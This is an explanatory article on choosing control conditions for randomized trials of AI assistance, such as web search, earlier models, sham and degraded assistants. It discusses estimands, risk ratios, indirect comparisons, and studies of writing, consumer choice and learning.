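# Active controls in trials of AI assistance: web search, earlier models, sham and degraded assistants

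## What the control group is for

A randomized controlled trial of AI assistance measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group works with the AI system, and the other does the same work under some other condition. The researchers then compare how many people in each group finished the task, how long they took, and how good their work was. Such trials have covered office work, programming, teaching and medicine. They have also covered misuse, where the worry is that a chatbot could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network.

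The control group works without the AI system, and whatever it gets instead is the comparator. The comparator can be nothing, a web search engine, an older AI model, or a tool that only looks like AI. People who study AI risk use the word "uplift" for the gain in human performance that access to AI causes, and an uplift figure means little unless the comparator is reported with it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running these trials. One of them gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers without it still have autocomplete and their usual editing software, so a trial of Copilot measures its effect relative to those tools. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some trials, such as one by Becker and colleagues, find no gain.

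### What random assignment does

The effect of an AI system on one person is something nobody can observe directly. Suppose a marketer writes a press release with a chatbot and gets a grade of 5 out of 7. To know what the chatbot did for her, one would need the grade she would have got for the same press release, on the same afternoon, without it. Statisticians write her grade with the AI as Y(1) and her grade without it as Y(0). The effect for her is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of those grades ever comes into existence. A trial gets around this by estimating an average over many people:

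average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The AI group supplies the average of Y(1) and the control group supplies the average of Y(0).

The substitution works only if the two groups would have performed alike under the same conditions. When people choose whether to use AI, the groups would usually perform differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that early adopters tend to be more technically skilled and more motivated than others, so a simple comparison of users with non-users counts some of the users' own ability as an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment removes that problem. In a large enough trial, it makes the groups roughly equal in skill, motivation, age and everything else, including things nobody measured. The staff who enrol participants must not be able to foresee the next assignment, or they could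 steer promising people into one group, so CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting randomized trials, has an item on how researchers concealed the sequence of assignments.

Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups at the start of a trial, but not differences in what happens to them afterwards. If the researchers treat the groups differently in some way unrelated to AI, the estimate will also include the effect of that difference.

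### What else differs between the groups

In the simplest design, one group gets a chatbot and the other gets only the task. The AI group may also get an account to set up, a training session, an unfamiliar screen layout and a staff member who answers questions, any of which could change how well they work. Training could help them even if they never opened the chatbot, while a tedious sign-up could leave them tired or impatient before they begin. If only the AI group gets training, researchers cannot tell whether a gain came from the AI, the training or both together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that the control group work in a placeholder interface with the same layout but with the AI features switched off.

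Researchers can match what the groups see on their screens more easily than how participants react to their assignment. Participants with a new AI tool may work better for a while because they are excited about it, and a short trial will end before the excitement fades. They may also try harder because they guess that the researchers hope to see an improvement. Researchers who are enthusiastic about AI may unintentionally give the AI group a fuller introduction.

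When control participants learn that they will not get the AI, some become discouraged and put in less effort, which makes the AI look better than it is. Others work harder to prove that they can do without it, which makes the AI look worse than it is. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone how large either effect is, so it would be wrong to assume that a control group given nothing in place of the AI always exaggerates the AI's benefit.

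Some of these differences don't matter for the question being studied. A company that plans to buy a chatbot and train its staff to use it may well want to know the combined effect of the chatbot and the training. Researchers make a mistake when they measure this combined effect and report it as the effect of the AI.

### Why participants nearly always know

Drug trials deal with people's reactions through blinding, which means keeping participants, staff or graders unaware of who is in which group. Trials usually do this with a placebo, an inert pill that looks like the real one. According to Huitfeldt's (2001) summary, the international drug-trial guideline ICH E10 opens by explaining why trials need a control group and how randomization and blinding keep bias out of the comparison. CONSORT lists participants, care providers, outcome assessors and data analysts as people whom researchers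 might blind.

Participants in a chatbot trial usually cannot be blinded. A patient can take an inert pill without noticing, because a working pill would have no visible effect in the first minute either. But a chatbot helps through words that the participant reads and uses, so participants can tell whether they have one. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also said that blinding participants is often infeasible because interaction with the AI is explicit, conversational and central to the task. Research ethics makes blinding harder still. Researchers should tell participants about the involvement of AI when asking for consent, so control participants who then find no AI on their screens can work out which group they are in.

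This leaves room for an expectation effect, a change in performance or ratings caused by what participants believe about their tool. A person who believes the chatbot is good may approach a hard task with more confidence or check its answers less carefully. Whether to call this an error depends on the purpose of the trial. If researchers want to isolate what the model itself can contribute, participants' beliefs confound the result. If they want to predict what will happen when an employer openly hands out the tool, a trial without those beliefs would be less realistic, because employees will have them too. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a choice of interpretation that researchers have to make, and partial measures such as blinding the graders do not remove the need to make it.

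Blinding the graders is still worth doing. Researchers can strip identifying information from the work, shuffle the order, and use graders who have no other part in the study. This keeps graders' opinions of AI from affecting the scores, as long as they cannot recognize AI-written text by its style. Blinding the graders does not affect how hard the participants tried.

### What researchers can give the control group

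Since researchers can seldom hide the AI, the remaining option is to choose the control condition so that the groups differ in less. An active control is a control group with a tool or activity of its own, so that the comparison is no longer something against nothing. Trials of AI assistance can use a no-tool control or one of four active controls:

- A no-tool control group does the task without any tool or substitute activity from the researchers.
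- A search arm may use the web but not AI assistants.
- An earlier-model arm works with an older or weaker language model, ideally through the same interface as the AI group.
- A sham assistant is a tool that researchers present as working AI although it gives no real help with the task.
- A degraded assistant is a working assistant that researchers have made worse on purpose, for example by inserting errors at a known rate.

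In drug trials, an active control is a treatment already known to work. The term is broader in trials of AI assistance, where even a useless tool can serve as one. ICH E10, as published by the FDA, the American drug regulator, lists placebo, no-treatment, dose-response, active (or "positive") and external controls. Of the controls in AI trials, a sham assistant is closest to a placebo, and a degraded assistant is somewhat like a lower dose.

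Some of the studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews limited the control group to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it access to human experts or alternative software. This choice affects the size of the result. According to ICH E10, as quoted in CACRS's *Controls of Clinical Trials* (2023), it also affects which inferences the trial allows, whether the trial is ethically acceptable, what kinds of people will take part, and whether regulators and the public will believe the outcome.

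### An early example: ChatGPT against Overleaf

One of the first trials of ChatGPT had an unusual active control, which shows what such a control can and cannot equalize. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated managers, grant writers, marketers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. The results are now dated because the experiment ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, when only 32% of the participants had ever used the chatbot.

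Each participant did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, with bonus payments for good work. Everyone did the first task without help from the study. Noy and Zhang then assigned about half of the participants to ChatGPT. This group had to register for an account, received guidance on using the chatbot, and was told that they could use it on the second task if they found it helpful. The control group had to register for Overleaf, an online editor for documents in the typesetting language LaTeX. The plan that Noy and Zhang filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, also required both groups to try their new tool and upload three screenshots as proof. Nobody told the control group that they could use Overleaf for the writing, and under 5% later said they had used it.

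The ChatGPT group took about 11 minutes (40%) less on the second task than the control group, which averaged 27 minutes. Quality was also 18% higher, with an average grade of about 4.5 with ChatGPT and 3.8 without, on a scale from 1 to 7. This gain is 0.45 standard deviations in the article's text and 0.41 in its chart, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.59. The graders were experienced professionals from the same occupations and did not know which group had produced the work.

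Noy and Zhang explain that they had the control group sign up for Overleaf to keep the time and hassle of signing up the same for both groups. If the control group had gone straight from one task to the next, only the ChatGPT group would have had an extra chore before the second task. People who are fed up with a survey tend to hurry, so some of the time saving could have been due to impatience. With Overleaf, both groups created an account, followed instructions on an unfamiliar website and took screenshots before they started writing again.

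The match was good but perhaps not perfect, since 11% of the ChatGPT group dropped out against 6% of the control group. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's sign-up was often down in early 2023. Expecting such outages, Noy and Zhang had registered a plan to collect data only during hours when the service was reliable. They checked whether the uneven dropout could explain their results and concluded that it could not.

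An active control does not by itself make expectations equal. Overleaf, a typesetting editor, gives a grant writer no reason to expect a better application, and the control group was not invited to use it anyway. The ChatGPT group enjoyed the work more, by about half a standard deviation, and came away more worried and more excited about AI in their occupations. These changes in attitude had disappeared by the follow-up survey two weeks later, so they look like a reaction to a first encounter with the tool. The enjoyment may simply have come from finishing sooner.

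Other evidence in the study suggests that belief was not the main cause of the better grades. Most people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with little or no editing, and those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used the chatbot scored no higher than that. Participants' expectations could not have affected the raw output, so if it earns the same grades, the gain in quality probably came from the text itself. The evidence is less conclusive about the time people took, because confidence in the chatbot may have led them to stop checking early. In a smaller arm, where everyone had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, grades rose by 0.33 standard deviations, but the result was not statistically significant.

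Between 10% and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT on the tasks, although the study had not offered it to them. This use of AI by control participants who were meant to work without it is called contamination, and it is less of a problem in drug trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, notes that people in an AI trial's control group can often get the "treatment" themselves. In the ChatGPT group, 20% chose not to use the chatbot. Both behaviors reduce the difference between the groups, so Noy and Zhang regard their figures as lower bounds on the effect of actually using ChatGPT. Two weeks after the experiment, 18% of the control group reported using ChatGPT at work in the past week, and 27% did after two months.

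## Deciding which question the trial should answer

Noy and Zhang could have given their control group a search engine instead of Overleaf. The ChatGPT group would have written the same press releases and reports, but the measured effect of ChatGPT would probably have been smaller, because a search engine helps more with writing than an unused typesetting editor does. Both estimates would be valid, but they would answer different questions, so researchers need to decide what they want to know before choosing a comparator.

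A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it estimates. According to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers should define the estimand before they collect data, and a complete definition covers the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any variables on which the analysis depends. Since the comparator is part of the definition, changing it changes the estimand, even if the people, tasks and grading stay the same. The glossary also includes a warning that some researchers use "baseline" for the control group and others use it for participants' scores before the trial. The two are not interchangeable, because a person's earlier score does not show how she would have done on the later task without AI.

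### One model with five effects

When a trial has only two conditions, Y(1) and Y(0) are enough to describe what could happen to each person. With several possible comparators, each person has several possible outcomes: Y(none) if she works without a tool, Y(search) if she works with a search engine, Y(new) if she works with the new model, and so on. Let μ stand for the average of one of these outcomes over everybody in the population, so that μ(search) is the average result if everybody used search. The effect of the new model relative to a comparator c is then

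effect relative to c = μ(new) − μ(c)

The term μ(new) is the same for every comparator. All the variation in the effect comes from μ(c).

An invented example shows how large this variation can be. Suppose a company gives each of its analysts one data problem and an hour to solve it, and 70% succeed with a new AI model. The table shows the percentage who would succeed under five other conditions. All of these figures are true averages, before any sampling error.

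| Control condition | Analysts who solve the problem | Gain with the new model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40% | 30 points | 1.75 |
| Sham assistant | 43% | 27 points | 1.63 |
| Web search | 55% | 15 points | 1.27 |
| Degraded assistant | 35% | 35 points | 2.00 |
| Earlier model | 62% | 8 points | 1.13 |

The 30-point gain over no tool measures how many more analysts solve the problem when given the new model than when given nothing. It includes all the effects of having the model, such as added confidence, and the effect of any discouragement in the control group.

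The comparison with the sham assistant answers the narrower question of how much the model's real help adds when both groups believe they have an AI assistant. It adds 27 points. The other 3 points, the difference between the sham and no tool, are the effect of believing in the assistant minus any points lost to time wasted on a useless one.

A trial with web search as the comparator measures how many more analysts would succeed if they had the new model instead of a search engine. If the AI group could also search the web, the trial would measure the effect of adding the model to search, which is a different estimand and could well be larger or smaller.

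The 8-point gain over the earlier model measures what the company would get from upgrading. It provides very little evidence about whether AI is useful, because both groups have AI.

The comparison with the degraded assistant produces the largest difference, 35 points. This measures how much better people do with the assistant being tested than with one that makes mistakes at a known rate. Presenting it as the benefit of the model would be misleading. Analysts with the degraded assistant do 5 points worse than analysts with no tool, so part of the difference is harm done by the errors the researchers added.

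Somebody could therefore truthfully report that the same model raises success by 8 points or by 35. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for longer than AI researchers, particularly in trials of psychotherapy, exercise programs and help with quitting smoking, where participants also usually know what they are getting. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened an expert panel to advise on comparators for such trials. The panel rejected the idea that a trial can find a treatment's effect independently of the comparator and context (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*).

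### Why ratios swell when few people succeed without help

Researchers often report a risk ratio, the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other. In the example it runs from 1.13 to 2.0. It depends on the control group's success rate in a second way, beyond the effect on the difference:

risk ratio = 1 + (difference ÷ control group's success rate)

If 55% of the search group succeeds and the new model raises that by 15 points, the ratio of the success rates is 1.27. With much harder problems, where 5% succeed with search and 20% with the new model, the gain would still be 15 points but the ratio would be 4. Going from 1% to 16% gives a ratio of 16. The control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. At 55%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.82 even if every analyst with the new model succeeds, but at 5% it can reach 20. Researchers can therefore obtain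 an impressive ratio by choosing tasks, or a comparator, with which the control group nearly always fails.

Such ratios are also unstable. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 2 succeed in the control group and 8 in the AI group. The ratio is 4. With one more success in the control group, it would be 2.7, and with one fewer, it would be 8, while the difference between the groups would change by only one percentage point either way. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

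The relative size of an effect also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. The new model's 8-point gain over the earlier one, from 62 to 70 successes in every hundred, is a 13% increase in successes and a 21% reduction in failures (from 38 to 30).

Ratios can still be useful. If a thousand people attempt something rare and dangerous, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 4% means 40 successes instead of 10, and "four times as many" describes that better than "3 points". It is best to report the success rate in each group, since readers can then work out the difference and either ratio.

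### Combining results from separate trials

Few trials have six groups. It is more common for one team to compare a new model with an earlier one while another team compares the earlier model with search. A reader who wants to know how the new model compares with search may try to chain the two results:

μ(new) − μ(search) = [μ(new) − μ(earlier)] + [μ(earlier) − μ(search)]

In the example, adding the two differences gives 8 + 7 = 15 points. This is correct because the earlier model's average is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Ratios are multiplied instead, which gives 1.129 × 1.127 = 1.27.

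Adding the differences is simple arithmetic within one trial, but across trials it works only if the borrowed difference, here the 7 points between the earlier model and search, would have been the same in the other trial. That assumption is safest when both teams studied the same kind of people, set the same tasks and measured the same outcome. Suppose the second team had instead recruited professional researchers, who are so good at searching that 65% succeed with search and 66% with the earlier model. Chaining would then give 8 + 1 = 9 points for the new model against search, although the true figure for the analysts is 15 and each team's own result is sound. If one team had counted solved problems while the other graded reports from 1 to 7, the differences could not be added.

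The shared comparator also has to be the same in both trials, and comparators with the same name can differ. Freedland and colleagues mention two trials with an "attention-placebo" group, which received a "health enhancement program" in one trial and support and discussion in the other. The panel cites analyses of trials for depression and social anxiety in which people assigned to no treatment or a placebo improved more than people assigned to a waiting list, though researchers often assume that these conditions are interchangeable. According to the introduction to *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*, trial reports often describe their comparators poorly, which makes it hard to correct for such differences afterwards. Comparators called "web search" could differ just as much between AI trials.

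For these reasons, Freedland and colleagues consider indirect comparisons more open to bias than direct ones. Reviewers using GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, mark evidence down when researchers have never tested two treatments against each other. But direct comparisons usually need many more participants, because a new treatment is seldom much better than an established one. Likewise, a trial would need many more participants to detect the 8-point difference between the two models than the 30-point gain over no tool.

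Drug regulators do rely on chaining in one important case, the non-inferiority trial, in which researchers try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. They then conclude that the new drug works, because earlier trials showed that the established one beats a placebo. The E10 guideline, ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), sets strict conditions for this argument. The researchers must choose a margin, the shortfall that their trial has to rule out. The margin cannot be larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the established drug can reliably be expected to have.

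In the example, the company might want to replace the earlier model with a cheaper one. The earlier model beats no tool by 22 points, so a cheaper model that falls 22 points short of it may be no help. If the earlier model's advantage over no tool had ranged from 12 to 22 points in previous trials, the margin could be at most 12. It should probably be smaller, since the company presumably wants to keep a good part of the benefit.

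ICH also asks that the new trial closely match the earlier ones in patients, other treatments allowed and outcomes measured, and it cautions that old trials may lose their relevance when standards of diagnosis and treatment change. This is a serious obstacle for trials of AI. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants were new to ChatGPT, so their result would be weak evidence in an indirect comparison for people who have used chatbots for years.

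### Starting from the purpose

Every comparator is right for some question, so the choice must depend on the purpose of the trial. ICH distinguishes between finding out whether a treatment works and finding out how it compares with another treatment. Freedland and colleagues separate three questions: whether a treatment works at all, how well it works relative to a realistic alternative, and how or why it works. They say that the best comparator for one of these questions is unlikely to be the best for another, and that many disputes about comparators are really about the purpose of the trial.

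The panel therefore recommends a fixed order of decisions. Researchers first define the trial's main purpose and pick the comparator that suits it best. They then look for barriers, such as cost or ethics, and modify the comparator if a small change would overcome them. If no acceptable change would work, they should reconsider the purpose instead of quietly substituting a comparator suited to a different one. Last, they consider the comparator's lesser limitations, which they should acknowledge and reduce where possible.

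This order can prevent a common mistake. Suppose the company wants to know what an upgrade is worth, but the developer has withdrawn the earlier model. The trial could easily use a search arm instead, but the result would then be 15 points rather than 8, and the company might pay for an upgrade based on a figure that doesn't measure the benefit of upgrading. Reviewers can cause the same problem by insisting on a different control group, and the panel warns them against doing so.

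Much of this thinking goes back to *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, by the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967). As Zwarenstein (2017) recounts, they began by claiming that most trials of treatments are badly formulated, because a trial may be meant to solve either of two different problems. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* quotes a passage that explains the distinction. In an explanatory trial, researchers define the treatments strictly and choose patients who suit them. In a pragmatic trial, they start with the patients to whom the conclusions should apply and define the treatments more loosely to fit those patients.

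Trials of AI assistance mostly serve one of three purposes: explaining why an AI system helps, deciding whether to adopt it, and judging how much risk it adds.

To find out why a system helps, researchers need a comparator that is identical to it except for the suspected cause. The panel's example is EMDR, a psychotherapy that includes guided eye movements. At least 15 trials have compared the therapy with and without the eye movements to find out whether they contribute anything. In the analysts' case, a trial could use a sham assistant to separate the model's real help from the effect of people's belief in it, and a degraded assistant to show how much of the benefit depends on accurate answers.

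A close match is hard to achieve, however. Freedland and colleagues describe a trial that compared cognitive behavioral therapy for recurrent depression with classes about the illness, which were supposed to provide everything except the therapy's special ingredients. The classes were 30 minutes shorter per session and different in content, and 73% of participants completed at least 12 of them, compared with 87% for the therapy. The comparator was therefore another, less engaging treatment. A dull sham assistant could have the same weakness, and some of the 27 points would then reflect boredom.

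For a decision about adoption, the comparator should be something people could use instead. The panel gives the example of a program to help family doctors' patients quit smoking. Doctors have guidelines for this but follow them inconsistently. Researchers could compare the program with whatever the doctors normally do, or make every doctor in the control group follow the guidelines. The guideline group would be more uniform and probably harder to beat, but less like ordinary practice. Researchers running an AI trial have a similar choice between a control group of analysts who search as they always have and one of analysts first trained to search well.

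The comparison also has to be fair. ICH notes that researchers can favor a new drug by giving the old one at too low a dose, by enrolling patients who have already failed to respond to it, or by measuring the outcome at a time that suits the new drug. An AI trial would be unfair in the same way if the search group had a poor internet connection, or if the researchers recruited people who had already given up on searching. But fairness does not require the two conditions to be alike in every respect. Freedland and colleagues imagine comparing a 6-session therapy with a 10-session therapy. Lengthening the shorter one would equalize the contact time, but the trial would then test a treatment that nobody offers. Similarly, if analysts normally finish sooner with a chatbot than with a search engine, the trial need not equalize their time, because the time saved is part of what the company would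 be buying.

A trial meant to judge added risk should estimate how much more people who might misuse the model could do with it than with existing tools, which risk assessors call marginal risk. If scores were 30 points higher with the new model than with no tools, and 15 points higher with a search engine than with no tools, a trial with a no-tool control would overstate the model's added effect by 15 points. A sham or degraded assistant is of little use as a control here, because people planning an attack don't have to choose between a working model and a broken one.

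The more serious error may also be different. The panel argues that early trials of a new therapy should not use too strong a comparator, because they might miss a real benefit and end promising work, while later trials should not use too weak a one, because doctors might adopt a useless therapy. When a trial measures the ability to do harm, missing a real gain may be the worse mistake at any stage. If so, researchers have good reason not to give the control group better tools or more support than the people they are worried about would have.

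Sources differ on whether one trial can serve several of these purposes. ICH says that including more than one type of control is often possible and advantageous. The NIH panel is more skeptical, because a trial that tries to answer several questions may answer all of them poorly. Glasziou (2023) takes a middle position on explanatory and pragmatic aims. One design can sometimes achieve both, researchers can sometimes place a small explanatory study inside a larger pragmatic one, and the two aims are rarely incompatible. Nesting a small study this way looks promising for AI, where a company could compare the new model with current practice among all its analysts and test a sham assistant on a few of them. Dividing participants evenly among six groups would be worse. With 600 analysts, each group would have 100 people instead of the 300 in a two-group trial, and the small but commercially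 important difference between the two models would be the hardest to detect.

### Is current practice the only comparison that matters?

For the company's decision about adoption, the only comparison that matters is between AI and what people already do. Most of these comparators are irrelevant to that decision, because no employer chooses between a chatbot and a fake chatbot. The NIH panel also prefers comparators that exist in ordinary practice to artificial ones, unless the purpose of the trial is to isolate a mechanism or a component.

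But what people do now often includes AI. This had begun by 2023, when some of Noy and Zhang's control group started using ChatGPT at work soon after the experiment. For workers like these, a search arm that forbids AI no longer represents usual practice. Like a sham, it exists only because researchers impose it. It may still be the right comparator, but researchers cannot justify it as realistic.

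Usual practice also changes quickly. Suppose that half of the company's analysts currently use the earlier model, 40% use search and 10% use nothing. If each tool works as well for the people who chose it as it does on average, 57% of the analysts will solve their problem:

0.5 × 62% + 0.4 × 55% + 0.1 × 40% = 57%

The new model's gain over usual practice is 13 points. If everybody switches to the earlier model during the following year, the gain shrinks to 8 points, although the new model is as good as it was. Once everybody uses the new model, the gain is zero, but the model is still helping, because the analysts would lose 15 points if they went back to search. A comparison with usual practice is valid only for one place and time, so the researchers have to record which tools the control group used and when.

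The objection fails altogether for the other two purposes. Usual practice differs from the new model in many ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference produced the gain. In a study of risk, the relevant practice is that of potential attackers, which may not resemble that of office workers. Even in medicine, usual care is not automatically a good comparator. According to Freedland and colleagues, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder of medical research, tells applicants to avoid it unless it is a legitimate and coherent option for patients.

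### Putting the comparator into the reported result

Readers who are told only that "AI improved performance by 15 points" can't tell what the AI was compared with, however carefully researchers chose the comparator. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a standard sentence that makes the comparator hard to leave out. Researchers fill in the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual (what the control group had instead) and the study period. The sentence ends with a statement of how far the result applies without further evidence.

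Suppose the company had run its trial with 400 analysts in each group and happened to observe exactly the true averages. For the search arm, the sentence would be:

> Among the company's analysts, assignment to the new model rather than to web search without AI raised the share who solved a single data problem in a one-hour session by an estimated 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 22). Generalizing beyond these analysts and this kind of problem requires more evidence.

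If the control group had used the earlier model, the estimate would be +8 points (interval 1 to 15), and the stated counterfactual would be "assignment to the earlier model". A reader who saw both sentences would not think the trials contradicted each other.

The word "assignment" means that the estimate includes analysts who had access to the new model but never opened it, so the result describes the effect of offering the model. The effect of using it is a different estimand, which researchers should report separately under the guidelines.

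The standard sentence would be more useful if it also gave the success rate in each group. It requires only the size of the change, so a reader who knows only that success rose by 15 points cannot tell whether it went from 55% to 70% or from 5% to 20%. The framework has also not yet been tested in pilot studies, according to the guidelines. The sentence is already easy to use for checking published claims, though. Someone who reads that "the new model makes analysts 75% more successful" can try to fill in the counterfactual and will find that the claim does not include one. In the example, 75% is the gain over having no tool, and the gain over the model that the analysts already had is 13%.

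## Using web search as the control condition in studies of work, learning and health

Many people without a chatbot search the web when they have a question, so a search engine is a natural comparator for any task that involves finding information. Researchers have given one to the control group in trials about shopping, studying and politics. In some trials, people with an AI tool did as well as people with a search engine and took half the time, but in others they learned less. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different questions and measured different outcomes.

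### Three ways to compare a chatbot with search

In a substitution design, one group has only the chatbot and the other has only the search engine. In an addition design, one group has both and the other has only the search engine. In a usual-practice design, one group has a chatbot and the other may use whatever it normally would.

With μ again standing for the average result if everybody worked under one condition, the first two designs estimate:

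substitution effect = μ(chatbot) − μ(search)

addition effect = μ(both) − μ(search)

The addition effect minus the substitution effect is μ(both) − μ(chatbot), the value of search to somebody who already has the chatbot. In the invented company, the substitution effect is 15 points (70% with the chatbot against 55% with search). If analysts with both tools used search to check the model's answers and 74% succeeded, the addition effect would be 19 points. If they lost time switching between the tools and only 67% succeeded, it would be 12. A trial that measures one effect therefore doesn't measure the other, or even set a limit on it.

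A trial with three groups can estimate both the substitution effect and the addition effect, because the search group serves as the control for each. In *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, Selker and Wu compared product searches with ChatGPT, with Google without its AI answers, and with both. Lists of search results were slower and less compelling than AI answers, even for people who were skeptical of generative AI. People might therefore hardly use the search engine when they have both tools, and the addition effect would then be close to the substitution effect.

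*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a more hopeful pattern, in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest keywords, then use a search engine to confirm facts and check sources. Researchers who give people both tools need to log which ones participants use. Otherwise, if the group with both tools does no better than the search-only group, they can't tell whether the chatbot didn't help or people never opened it.

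In a usual-practice design, the control group's average is a mixture, like the 57% for the company's analysts with their usual tools.

An employer whose staff will keep their web browsers after they get a chatbot needs to know the addition effect. A teacher deciding which tool students should use for research needs to know the substitution effect, and a health service that might direct patients to a chatbot needs a comparison with what patients already do. Most of the experiments below use substitution. This design is the easiest to interpret because each person has one tool, but it is the least like ordinary work, where few people have to give up search to use a chatbot.

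### Choosing a car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, made the web search and AI conditions unusually alike. They asked 90 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine running a delivery service and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. Both groups worked on the same screen, had a short tutorial and could make up to 10 searches per choice. The researchers told neither group what technology its tool used.

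They also prevented the AI tool from holding a conversation. It treated each query as new, and it had hidden instructions to refuse questions that referred to earlier answers. This made the tool more like a search engine, but it meant the experiment tested AI-written answers rather than a full chatbot.

People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, and people with the search engine took 3.4 minutes. On the first four choices, the AI group was correct 95% of the time and the search group 92%, which was not a statistically significant difference. An early comparison of ChatGPT with Google, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, had a similar outcome. ChatGPT users scored 8.55 out of 10 for correct answers and Google users 8.77, but the Google users took significantly longer.

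For the fifth choice, Spatharioti and colleagues picked a vehicle that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. The tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a roomy SUV look cramped. The search group was right 93% of the time and the AI group only 47%. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those received a wrong answer and accepted it. The two groups nevertheless rated their tools as equally reliable.

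These results make it possible to work out how much the overall verdict depends on the choice of tasks. At face value, the AI tool gained 3 points of accuracy on an ordinary choice and lost 46 on the hard one. If a share p of all choices are hard, the AI group's overall advantage in accuracy is

3 × (1 − p) − 46 × p

The two tools come out even when p, the share of hard choices, is about 6%. The AI tool does slightly better when the share is lower and worse when it is higher. The researchers chose to make one of the experiment's five choices hard, so an average over all five would have reflected that decision as much as the tools. They sensibly analyzed the hard choice separately. Newer models may well report this car's cargo space correctly, but the same problem arises in any trial where the AI is reliable on some tasks and not on others.

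A second experiment, which had no search group, suggests why searchers avoided the mistake. In it, 120 people used an AI tool built on GPT-3, and some of them saw numbers highlighted in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. On the hard choice, 26% were right without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% with both red highlighting and green highlighting on high-confidence numbers. People were willing to check when something prompted them to, and search results already offer prompts of this kind, including the name of the website and disagreement between pages.

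### Studying for a fixed time

Students who save time by using an AI assistant may learn less because they spend less time studying. To remove this difference in time, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, gave every participant exactly 20 minutes. Students at a German university had to advise a fictitious friend on whether mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen might harm his health. In April and May 2023, 47 students researched the question with Google and 44 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They wrote their recommendations afterwards, without access to notes, web pages or the chat.

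The Google group gave better justifications, averaging 1.87 points out of 7 compared with 1.20 for the ChatGPT group, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The students also rated how demanding the research had been, on scales from 1 to 7. Learning psychologists distinguish effort wasted on sorting through badly presented material from "germane" load, the effort that goes into understanding. ChatGPT users reported less of both, but the gap was wider for germane load (3.14, compared with 4.79 for the Google group).

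Students who reported more germane load tended to write better justifications, with a correlation of 0.38. This fits the idea that ChatGPT spared students some work that would have helped them learn, but it is not strong evidence, because keen students may both try harder and write better with any tool. Another possible explanation is that the graders looked for particular points about the risks, and ChatGPT mentioned fewer of them than the web pages did.

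A longer experiment produced results more favorable to the chatbot. In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 92 students study on three separate days, once with textbooks, once with Google and once with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-4o. Each day had a different topic (the solar system, statistical sampling or databases), and the researchers varied which tool was paired with each topic. After 40 minutes of study, students drew a map of the concepts they had learned and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Two weeks later they answered the same questions in a different order.

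ChatGPT users put an average of 23.8 concepts on their maps, compared with 18.7 for textbook users. Both ChatGPT and Google users outscored textbook users on the immediate test. Without the Google group, the result would have looked like a success for AI, but the Google users' scores suggest that students benefited from being able to look things up quickly, which either tool allowed. Textbook users were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had disabled keyword search in the PDF textbooks.

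Yang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was worse than books for long-term retention, but their evidence is rather weak. They report that the ChatGPT group's lead over the textbook group was smaller after two weeks than on the same day, which does not show that ChatGPT users had fallen behind, and no single topic showed a clear difference. They report no significant difference between ChatGPT and Google on either test. GPT-4o also wrote the test questions, which the researchers and subject experts then checked. This could have favored the ChatGPT users if the model's explanations tended to stress the same points as its questions.

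### Giving both groups the same facts

Stadler and colleagues could not tell whether their ChatGPT users did worse because they put in less effort or because they saw different facts. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tried to separate these explanations in a *PNAS Nexus* paper. Their abstract, reprinted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They theorize that people who read a chatbot's summary end up with shallower knowledge than people who search the web, even when the core facts are the same, because web searchers have to find and combine sources themselves.

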